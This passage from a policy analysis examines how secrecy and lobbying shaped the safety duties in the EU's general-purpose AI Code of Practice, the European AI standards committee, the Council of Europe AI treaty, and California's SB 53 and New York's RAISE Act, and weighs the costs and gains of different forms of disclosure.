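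| External evaluation before release | A commitment that didn't define an adequate assessor | Required if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise of its own | Required from November 2025 unless the model is as safe as an existing one | Same, with no later start date; covers tests of the model, not the whole risk assessment |
| Publication of frameworks and model reports | Required; providers called it too burdensome | Required, with some redactions; a shorter model card can replace the report | Required only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Same condition, and a summary is enough |
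| Incident reporting | Required; unclear about near misses | "Without undue delay"; keep records for 12 months; near misses optional | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days; keep records for 36 months; include known near misses | Same deadlines; reasonable suspicion triggers all of them; keep records for five years |
| Whistleblower protection | A commitment with little detail | Reporting channels and protections under EU law, for firms with over 50 staff | No retaliation, for firms of any size | No retaliation, as one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture |
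| Model security | No set level | SL3, with a list of required measures | SL3 or equivalent, with the measures as examples; higher if the provider foresees stronger attackers | The provider sets its own goal; listed measures or equivalents required |

| Provision | One to two (public) | Two to three (public) | Three to final (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks | Unclear | Weaker | Slightly stronger |
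| External evaluation | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Publication | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Incident reporting | Mixed | Stronger | Mostly stronger |
| Whistleblower protection | Stronger | Mixed | Weaker |
| Model security | Stronger | Mixed | Mixed |

In the closed stage, two of the six duties became stronger, two became weaker and two changed in both directions. Between drafts two and three, one became stronger, two became weaker and three changed in both directions. On this count, safety duties fared no worse in the closed stage than in the public stage before it. The count is crude because it gives a small gain the same weight as a large loss, and another reader could classify some of the mixed changes differently.

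The chairs also used the closed stage to take back some concessions to companies. In draft three, they had turned the required security measures into examples after complaints that the list was too prescriptive. The final Code makes the measures binding again, unless a company achieves the same protection in another way. Draft three had also removed a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models, to avoid "unnecessary work". The final Code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But the chairs dropped a duty to send the AI Office an assessment of each new model during development, a part they had warned in March that they would simplify.

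The duty to publish is the only one that became weaker at every step. Providers objected to publishing full model reports, so draft two let them substitute a shorter document. In draft three, the chairs made publication conditional "to better align with the AI Act". In the final Code, providers publish only summaries and can remove sensitive commercial information. Earlier drafts had allowed such removals only if the commercial harm outweighed the benefit to society. Throughout, providers had to give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of an update, so the changes reduced access for researchers, journalists and charities but not for the regulator.

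The weakening of whistleblower protection was the largest loss of the closed stage. Draft three would have committed companies not to retaliate against any worker who told the authorities about systemic risks. The final text describes retaliation in more detail, down to bad performance reviews, but only in a list of signs of a healthy risk culture, and a company could meet the measure by showing other signs from the list. The EU's whistleblower directive still protects workers, because the AI Act applies it to reports of infringements. Draft three would also have covered a worker who reported a dangerous capability that broke no rule.

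The loss of SL3 matters less than it might seem, because the security goal that companies now set for themselves must still cover the kinds of attacker SL3 was aimed at in the drafts. These are insiders and outside attackers equivalent to about ten professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. The goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects, which could include states. Draft three had named a higher RAND level, SL4, for companies that foresaw stronger attackers, but the final Code lets the company choose its level of protection. The chairs also exempted any model less capable than one the public can already download, which is reasonable because stealing it would give a thief little.

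External evaluation stayed in the Code despite opposition from providers, who feared that it would turn into approval before release. The main exemption is for a model that is as safe as a "safe reference model". For example, suppose a company's safe reference model scores 70 on a test of biological knowledge. A new model that scores 69 may not need outside testing for that risk, if nothing else suggests greater danger, but one that scores 85 would. New flagship models usually outperform their predecessors, so the exemption should mostly help smaller and cheaper ones. A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may also go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

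Incident reporting improved most, probably because hardly anyone opposed it. The chairs recorded broad agreement that the duty mattered, along with requests for clearer deadlines and longer record-keeping. The final Code requires a company to report within two days if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, draft three gave companies ten days to report grave physical harm, while the final Code keeps that deadline only for deaths and allows 15 days for other serious harm to health.

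The chairs explained individual changes in the second and third drafts, but they published no further drafts, and the final chapter has no such notes. A reader can learn why the chairs moved discrimination in March but not why they later demoted whistleblower protection.

### Did Google and Microsoft get discrimination moved?

Draft two included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks every signatory had to assess. The chairs had in mind biased models making important decisions about large numbers of people, or passing their bias on to products built by other firms. Google and Microsoft sent member states papers asking for assessment of this risk to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording.

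In draft three, the chairs moved discrimination to the list of other risks. Companies then had to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable. In March 2025, eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter to her that the measures against fundamental rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations had become voluntary.

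The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated or that both copied another document, such as a trade association's paper. It doesn't show that the chairs acted on the request, and there are several other possible explanations.

The chairs said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most capable models, and that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, including those on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with the rest. This is plausible because weak models can be biased too, and the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a link to advanced capabilities. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and it had not changed since December, when the chairs kept discrimination on the list. They changed their minds in less than three months and didn't record who or what had persuaded them.

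The chairs may also have had a practical reason. In draft two, they had looked for risks that a model's developer could meaningfully assess. Whether bias amounts to illegal discrimination depends partly on how a customer uses the model, which might screen job applicants or translate menus. Not everyone agrees that customers should be responsible for bias. Responding to draft three, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, for which governments set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle. By that reasoning, it is more efficient to find bias once in the model than many times in the products built on it.

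Politics could also have shortened the list of risks. In February 2025, between the two drafts, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was promoting Europe as a leading "AI continent". Virkkunen promised, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs may have concluded that a shorter list would be easier to get approved. That would still be company influence if the criticism had prompted the promise, but not if the Commission was already set on lighter rules. The AI Office had also added a note to draft two suggesting that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, so it had doubts about the list before the companies could respond to that draft.

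Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks it equally likely that the companies could or couldn't sway the chairs on this point, and that the chance of the change was 90% if they could. If they couldn't, the chairs might still have made the change for legal or political reasons. If the chance of that was 50%, seeing the change the companies had requested should raise the observer's belief in their influence from 50% to 64%. If it was only 10%, the belief should rise to 90%. The argument over capture is therefore mostly about how likely the chairs were to move discrimination anyway. The minutes of the provider workshops would help, because they should show whether the companies raised the subject and how the chairs responded.

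The model companies also disagreed with one another. Hugging Face, which was on the list of workshop invitees, criticised draft three in *EU AI Act* (2025) for enshrining two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk and for weakening transparency. It said this was a concern for smaller organisations. Google and Microsoft's success on discrimination was therefore not a success for every company with access to the chairs.

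The closed stage brought a partial reversal. Companies must now compile a list of other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, and describe this process to the AI Office, though discrimination didn't return to the mandatory list. The chairs also added the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that companies should consider. Any effect the March protests had came during this stage, which the protesters couldn't observe.

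### Other requests from the companies

A single request is a small sample. The chairs' notes and the lobbying papers record several others.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make external testing voluntary | Some participants; providers opposed strict requirements | Refused, with exemptions |
| Avoid any approval before release | Providers | Granted; model reports are due at release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
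| Publish less | Providers | Granted in each draft and again in the final Code |
| Hold fewer assessments at fixed intervals | Providers in particular | Granted in draft three, partly reversed in the final Code |
| Be able to reject evaluators who won't protect trade secrets | Some participants | Granted in draft three |
| Soften the checks on copyright in training data | Google and Microsoft, among others | Largely granted in draft three |

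This list probably exaggerates the companies' success. The chairs wrote the notes to explain what they had changed, so requests they ignored rarely appear. The notes also record wins for other participants, such as the longer retention of incident records. A fair comparison would need all the written submissions, sorted by sender.

Copyright was the most contested subject. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Draft two called for companies to carry out copyright checks on datasets they got from others, but draft three called only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The industry had therefore spent most of its effort outside the safety chapter, which may partly explain why the duties on testing and incidents survived.

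### The threat not to sign

Companies also had a source of power that didn't depend on secrecy, so publishing every workshop's minutes would not have removed it. The Code is voluntary, so a company could threaten not to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said publicly in early 2025 that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google publicly cast doubt on its own participation.

Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let the companies use their signatures to dilute the text. A civil society representative made the same point to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that without those signatures the Code would be "a joke".

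Another invented example shows when the threat should work. Suppose there are five large providers, and public safety gains 10 units for each one that signs a strict code and 7 for each one that signs a weaker code. All five would sign the weak code, giving 35 units, but only three would sign the strict one, giving 30. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign, so the strict code is better if the Commission can make each of the other two take precautions worth more than 2.5 units. The threat should therefore work only to the extent that the Commission doubts it can enforce the Act against companies that refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its position, since it could have adopted a code without the companies' agreement.

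The US government added to the pressure on the EU. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned at the AI summit in Paris that regulation could kill the technology, and the Trump administration also threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes or fines on American technology companies. At the end of April, during the closed stage, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in applying the AI Act. The EU did not pause the rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the main testing and reporting duties stayed in the Code. The letter may still have affected the Code's wording in ways outsiders cannot see.

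Civil society groups could also threaten to leave, but with much less effect. A charity's departure would take some legitimacy from the Code, whereas a developer's refusal to sign would leave the Code with no direct effect on that developer's models. Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models, walked out. Others considered following but decided the text would get worse without them. One representative described having to choose between giving the process a "rubber stamp" and letting the minimum standards fall.

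By August 2025, most of the leading American and European developers had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. It had announced this in February, months before the final text existed, so further concessions would probably have done little to change its mind. Google's earlier doubts may have been a bargaining tactic, or changes to the draft may have satisfied it.

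### The contractors' ties to model companies

The AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to help run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium managed communication with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written submissions. Someone who summarises hundreds of submissions can affect which arguments the chairs notice, even without drafting any of the code.

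All three contractors had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and gave the firm a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

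EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interest could affect its independence, and the Commission had asked bidders whether they had one. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that these ties were such a conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has advised the European Parliament on the subject, said that ties to a company aren't automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion, but that the arrangement could still be a political problem. Large consultancies often work for large technology companies, so the Commission might have had trouble finding one without such ties.

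Nobody has shown that the consortium distorted a summary. The Commission didn't reply to the campaigners before they published, Wavestone cited its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors didn't respond. The most direct way to check for distortion would be to compare the consortium's summaries with the original submissions. Publishing the contractors' declarations of interest would be easier and would reveal nothing about anyone's negotiating position.

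### Checks and advice since publication

In 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, began examining whether the Code's terms on energy reporting match the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Such a review is useful because the Code, which independent experts wrote and companies helped to shape, is supposed to explain the law without weakening it. But the review comes after the companies have signed, and the Ombudswoman can only recommend changes. Whether participants could have spotted a mismatch earlier depends on when the disputed terms entered the text. The chairs published a standard documentation form with the third draft, but outsiders saw nothing further until July 2025.

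Besides the AI Board, two bodies can now advise on how the Code works. The Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and companies that sign the Code must consider the panel's information when they look for risks. The Advisory Forum has members from industry, small companies, civil society and academia. The Act requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it appoints them, and the Forum must publish an annual report on its work.

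The Forum gives civil society a standing place in the discussion, which the provider workshops did not. But it only advises, and its influence on the Code will depend on when the Commission reopens the text. In draft three, the chairs recommended a full review every two years, which would put the next one in mid-2027. They also wanted a way to make emergency updates if a model threatened imminent, large-scale and irreversible harm, but they had not decided who should write such updates or who should see them first.

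## Comparison cases: AI standards, a treaty and two US state laws

Other bodies have written AI rules since 2022, some more secretly than in the EU's trilogues and some with more public drafting. If privacy helps negotiators agree and also favours insiders, both effects should appear in these cases too.

### Standards for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write these standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does the work. Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose AI models, so they show how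 a closed drafting body works but not what happened to the duties on frontier developers.

JTC 21 is harder to follow than a trilogue. It publishes neither its members' names nor its minutes, and participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who else was present. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which trade unions produce to widen participation, states that all ongoing projects are confidential. The public can comment on a draft standard only once it is nearly finished.

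The committee's members don't know much about one another either. Its online list gives the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an anonymous expert recalls hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. If seven of ten speakers share an employer, the committee has heard four independent views instead of ten. Arguments for private bargaining don't justify this secrecy, because hiding employers from the other negotiators doesn't help anyone to compromise.

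The campaigners searched LinkedIn and other websites to find out who was on the committee, and identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200 and acknowledged that most members came from industry.

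A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. This may differ from the campaigners' figure because the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. Doing the same in the campaigners' sample would raise the share of members outside industry from 45% to 62%. Outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified consultants, because only participants can open the platform that holds the results. Consultants also don't have to disclose publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell whether they should count as independents or as industry.

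### The complaint and the Ombudswoman's decision

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, asking that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which explains why a private body's documents might be a public matter. The EU's Court of Justice has held that these standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

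The Commission's first defence was that it had nothing to release. It had told the campaigners that the responsible department didn't receive agendas or minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act could log in to the platform where the committee keeps its papers. Because the right of access covers only documents that an institution holds, the Commission could read minutes that the public couldn't obtain from it.

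It also argued that a draft standard isn't part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. This ground for refusal is broader than any the Council successfully defended in the De Capitani cases, because it would cover every JTC 21 paper.

The Commission declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems and understand them best. That is a fair objection to the ban, but not to the request to publish affiliations, which would let the same companies take part openly.

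The strongest part of the defence was that the committee is supervised. Seven officials observe it, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed every draft and found several problems. The Commission will review the final texts before citing them, and member states and the Parliament can object afterwards.

In April 2026, the Ombudswoman wrote that important questions about transparency remained, including whether the Commission had legal means to require more of it (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, would review the substance of the standards, and was working to involve civil society more (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures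 transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more open procedures. Her office announced the result under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudswoman judged how well the Commission had supervised the process, but she didn't rule on whether secrecy had changed any standard. The EU may soon be able to turn her suggestions into law, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards (Adach 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

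### Did the companies on JTC 21 get what they wanted?

The best-documented dispute concerns quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. An anonymous expert who sat on both the European and international committees said large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and also edited the European project. The international standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, and the expert said this would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits.

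The companies lost this argument. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for the AI Act. Although the companies were the best-represented group, negotiating in private did not get them the text they wanted, probably because the Commission had observers in the room and could veto the final text.

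But the dispute held up work on the standard for more than a year, and delay can benefit companies that would have to comply. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. None had appeared in the Official Journal by February 2026, when the Commission told the Ombudsman it was concerned about the delay. JTC 21 was the most closed of these bodies and its work was late, so it also counts against a simple version of the case for secrecy.

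### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In 2022, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began negotiating the first international treaty on AI. Non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part as observers, as did companies and civil society groups.

Press reports in January 2023 said that the drafting had moved to a group of states at the request of the United States. The records support this but put the start earlier. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended on behalf of business, reports in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States made the proposal in September 2022 and that Canada and the United Kingdom supported it. The ICC adds that nobody formally approved the idea, although the minutes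 recorded it as approved. In the official record, the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the chair states that the committee had already taken the decision in September.

*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes the news site Euractiv as reporting that the motive for secrecy was to stop countries' positions becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty. The official records contain no mention of pressure.

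Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, asked the committee in January 2023 to let them join the drafting group or at least watch it. Four member states supported closer observation. The United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the original decision to exclude observers, according to ICC, and the other countries agreed. The United States had asked for the closed group, but European governments chose not to reopen it.

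Observers kept more access than outsiders get to a trilogue. The full committee met before and after each drafting session. Within days of a session, observers were to receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and they could propose wording. Companies had no better formal position than charities. Meta and Microsoft attended the January meeting, but neither could enter the drafting group, so a company had to go through a government to influence the drafting itself. Model companies, by contrast, had their own workshops on the EU's Code of Practice.

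Confidentiality soon broke down. According to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023), the chair complained in February that people had disclosed particular delegations' positions. He argued that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The secretariat raised the classification of the committee's papers from "restricted" to "confidential", and at the same meeting the committee told it to publish the draft on which the talks would start. The leaks may have led to both steps, which together resemble the Ombudsman's distinction between texts and bargaining positions. But the committee didn't keep publishing the text as it changed. The public still couldn't read the finished draft when Lamont (2024) analysed it that March in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*.

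### What happened to the duties on private companies

Statewatch's account suggests that the closed group did not remove duties on companies from an earlier, more open text, because the "zero draft" of 2022 applied only to AI systems that the public sector operated. Several delegations asked for the treaty to cover private companies as well, but the United Kingdom did not ask for this in its comments.

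In June 2023, Euractiv reported an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. That push led to a stalemate in January 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that bound companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* recounts that hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter that month. The same countries were still pressing for an exemption in the last week of negotiations.

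| Stage | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 2022 | Outside the treaty |
| Comments from delegations, September 2022 | Several governments ask to include them |
| Plenary of January 2024 | Stalemate over whether to include them |
| Treaty adopted in May 2024 | Full duties when they act for a public authority; otherwise each government must address the risks, and chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures" |

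The closed stage made the treaty slightly stronger than the zero draft, because governments must now do something about private AI. But the treaty is weaker than several delegations had wanted, because a government can comply without imposing any of the treaty's own duties on a company such as OpenAI or Google. Civil society also lost on national security. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* had opposed a blanket exemption, but the final treaty doesn't require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

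The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the compromise treaty, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Negotiating in private may have made it easier for each side to accept an optional clause. But the American position was public for the last nine months of the talks, and its force came from the threat not to sign. Model companies also threatened not to sign the Code of Practice.

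An earlier stage had been much more open. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* reports that, over two years, civil society observers took part in all the meetings of the expert group that did the preparatory work for the treaty. That group produced only a non-binding list of possible elements, so its members had less to lose from being watched. Governments asked for privacy when the committee turned to binding text.

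### California's SB 53

California's process began in public. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier AI, and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks, and published the final version in June. It favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, along similar lines.

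California's legislature publishes each amended version of a bill, and the state constitution requires the final text to be online for 72 hours before the vote. Legislators, the governor's office and companies negotiate the amendments in private, so a reader can date each change to SB 53 but can't see who asked for it. The last major amendments appeared in early September 2025, about a week before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

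The amendments removed a duty, due to begin in 2030, to hire independent auditors, and cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The main transparency duties survived. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The expert report's recommendations supported outside assessment, but the final law left out the audits. Critics could compare the law with the report's reasoning because it was published early, but nobody had to explain why the bill departed from it.

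### New York's RAISE Act

The most important change to New York's RAISE Act came after the legislature passed it in June 2025. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsors. The governor signs the bill as passed, and legislators promise to amend it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025. Press reports that month said she had first proposed replacing most of it with the wording of California's law.

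| Provision | Before the last private talks | After them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| SB 53: highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that create serious danger | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| RAISE: unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
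| RAISE: highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE: incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| RAISE: supervision | No dedicated office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

The ban was the most demanding provision in either bill, because it could have stopped a company from releasing a model. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, a first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the old maximum of $30 million would have been 6%. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

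In both states, the private talks removed a constraint on what companies do and cut the fines by 90%, but kept the duties to publish and report. The AI Act trilogues of 2023 had a similar result. Companies may object less to reporting duties because reporting is a small burden until something goes wrong. Legislators may also think reporting matters more, because the regulator can't act on what it doesn't know.

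The June bill may be the wrong baseline for judging the RAISE deal, because Hochul could have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Suppose, with invented values, that the sponsors valued the June bill at 10, the amended law at 6 and a veto at 0. They should then have accepted the amendments unless they thought Hochul was more than 60% likely to sign the original. Outsiders don't know what Hochul told the sponsors, so they can't tell whether the sponsors conceded too much.

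The companies had also lobbied openly. A political fund backed by technology investors had more than $100 million to spend on elections, and in November 2025 it named Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, as its first target. On 11 December, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, which gave Hochul another reason to stay close to California's law. She would have faced these pressures even if she and the sponsors had negotiated in public.

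### How much four cases can support

The two state laws are the clearest examples of safety duties becoming weaker in private. But even if closed stages were equally likely to strengthen or weaken a law, two independent laws would both become weaker a quarter of the time. These two also aren't independent, because New York's governor used California's law as her model. Whether the treaty became weaker or stronger depends on the baseline, and JTC 21 has published too little text for anyone to compare its drafts.

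The evidence on how secrecy affects agreement is weaker still. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the treaty all ended in a deal, but people study them because they did. The four bodies also differ in who can veto, who can walk away, how technical the subject is and how much the companies care about it. There are more differences than cases, so a researcher can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of the other differences.

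The cases can still disprove claims that something always happens. JTC 21 shows that a closed committee can work slowly and reject what its best-represented members want. SB 53 shows that starting negotiations openly doesn't guarantee that a duty will survive the final round.

New York could supply a much larger sample than a pair of related laws. Its governors negotiate chapter amendments to many bills every year, and both the version the legislature passed and the amended one are public. A researcher could compare bills on which companies lobbied heavily with similar bills on which they didn't, and count how often the private stage reduced duties or penalties in each group. The result wouldn't be specific to AI.

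## What disclosure would cost or gain for safety provisions

Negotiators can combine secrecy and openness by publishing some documents, withholding others and deciding when to release each. Six forms of disclosure would fit a trilogue or the drafting of a code, and the evidence that they would harm bargaining is much stronger for some than for others.

### Six forms of disclosure

| Form | What outsiders learn | Who could use it | Evidence of harm to bargaining |
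|---|---|---|---|
| Four-column document, updated live | Each compromise as negotiators write it | Companies, governments and campaigners with staff who can respond within hours | The strongest: watched negotiators hold out in models and experiments, and governments' positions harden |
| Four-column document, after each meeting | The state of the text between meetings | Smaller groups too, if the next meeting is weeks away | Similar reasons, probably weaker; nobody has measured the difference |
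| Four-column document, after adoption | How the text changed | Researchers, voters, courts and whoever negotiates the next amendment | Little |
| Log of contacts and written submissions | Who asked for what | Rival lobbies, campaigners, journalists and the negotiators themselves | Almost none |
| Minutes of company-only workshops | What companies told the drafters, and the replies | Other participants, if the minutes arrive before comments close | No direct evidence; companies might speak less frankly |
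| Reasons for each deleted or weakened duty | Why the duty shrank | Members of Parliament before the final vote; later, courts and drafters | Almost none |

Publishing the four-column document would reveal little to the other side, which has already seen most of the wording. But voters, party colleagues, national governments and lobbyists could punish negotiators for a concession the same evening. Negotiators might respond by leaving the compromise column empty until the last night, which would make live publication useless.

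ClientEarth also wants a public overview of the table, with agreed rows in green, rows under technical discussion in yellow and rows that need a political decision in red. The request was reasonable, because the agendas it obtained for the packaging talks listed row numbers from a table it couldn't see. The overview wouldn't expose anyone's concession, but lobbyists could use it to see which rows were still open.

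Releasing the text after each meeting would let outsiders respond without watching the negotiators edit. If the institutions had published the AI Act amendments on the morning after the April 2026 trilogue, outsiders would have had a week to comment, but they would have seen the final session's concessions only when the deal was announced. Text released after adoption comes too late to change that law but can help with the next amendment. Federal Reserve officials spoke differently once they expected transcripts to be published, but those transcripts quoted individuals, while the four-column document attributes positions only to institutions.

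A log of contacts is most useful if it records what each visitor wanted. Kergueno and colleagues found from published meeting records that Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU rules, disclosed 12 meetings with interest representatives in the three months before the Commission proposed Omnibus I. A third were with organisations based outside the EU or representing US business. Such a list doesn't show what any of them asked for.

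A journalist asked the European Commission for records of meetings it held with Thorn while preparing a law against child sexual abuse. Thorn develops and sells tools for detecting child sexual abuse material online. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request*, the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have released the records so that people could check how outside input had shaped the proposal, but the Commission refused. A full archive of submissions would also support the automated analysis of lobbying texts that *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) recommends.

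A log could also harm safety. An employee of a model company who wanted to warn a rapporteur about a dangerous release might stay away if the meeting would be listed online a week later. An exemption for people who don't represent an organisation would solve most of this problem.

Companies had little reason to reveal trade secrets at the workshops for the Code of Practice, because just over 30 companies, many of them competitors, were invited. They could still reasonably fear that minutes would expose some, but summarising the arguments without naming speakers would reduce that risk.

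Published reasons reveal the least, because the negotiators write them after the bargaining is over. The real reason for a change may be a trade, such as giving up outside testing to get stricter incident reporting, but politicians may prefer to write only that the text "strikes a balance". A rule could make such vague explanations harder to give by requiring them to quote the earlier wording, state what replaced it and cite the evidence they relied on.

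### What happened when the EU opened part of its trade talks

The EU tried partial openness in the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement it began negotiating with the United States in 2013. Much of the agreement concerned regulation, such as food and product standards, and critics feared that it would weaken protection for the public. *From Access to Documents to Consumption of Information* (Coremans, 2017) traces how the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, became more open. In early 2014 the Commission mainly explained how the talks worked. EU governments released its negotiating mandate that October. In January 2015 the Commission began posting its own legal proposals online, and it later added a glossary and a reader's guide.

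The Commission still kept its offers on tariffs and other market access confidential because it expected to trade them for American concessions. The United States published none of its proposals and objected to releasing the joint text, so outsiders could read what the EU had asked for but not what the two sides had agreed. Business groups praised the talks as unusually transparent, while Corporate Europe Observatory's *TTIP talks* (2015) described them as still under "a cloak of secrecy".

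Publication didn't give business and public interest groups equal access to the negotiators. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 121 private lobby meetings on TTIP in Cecilia Malmström's first six months as trade commissioner, The Independent reported. The count covered Malmström, her cabinet and the head of her department. Business lobbyists had 100 of the meetings and public interest groups had 20. Campaigners could make this count because the Commission had started to publish lists of such meetings, but the lists covered only its most senior officials and didn't report what was discussed.

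*How Much Is Enough?* (Gheyle and De Ville, 2017) compared what different groups wanted to see, using 49 submissions to a 2014 Ombudsman consultation. Of the 33 NGOs and trade unions, 25 asked for the EU's proposed texts and 20 for lists of officials' meetings with outsiders. Most business groups were satisfied and mainly wanted the Commission to explain the talks better. Four of them also asked for online access to confidential documents for a restricted group of stakeholders, which would have kept insiders better informed than everyone else.

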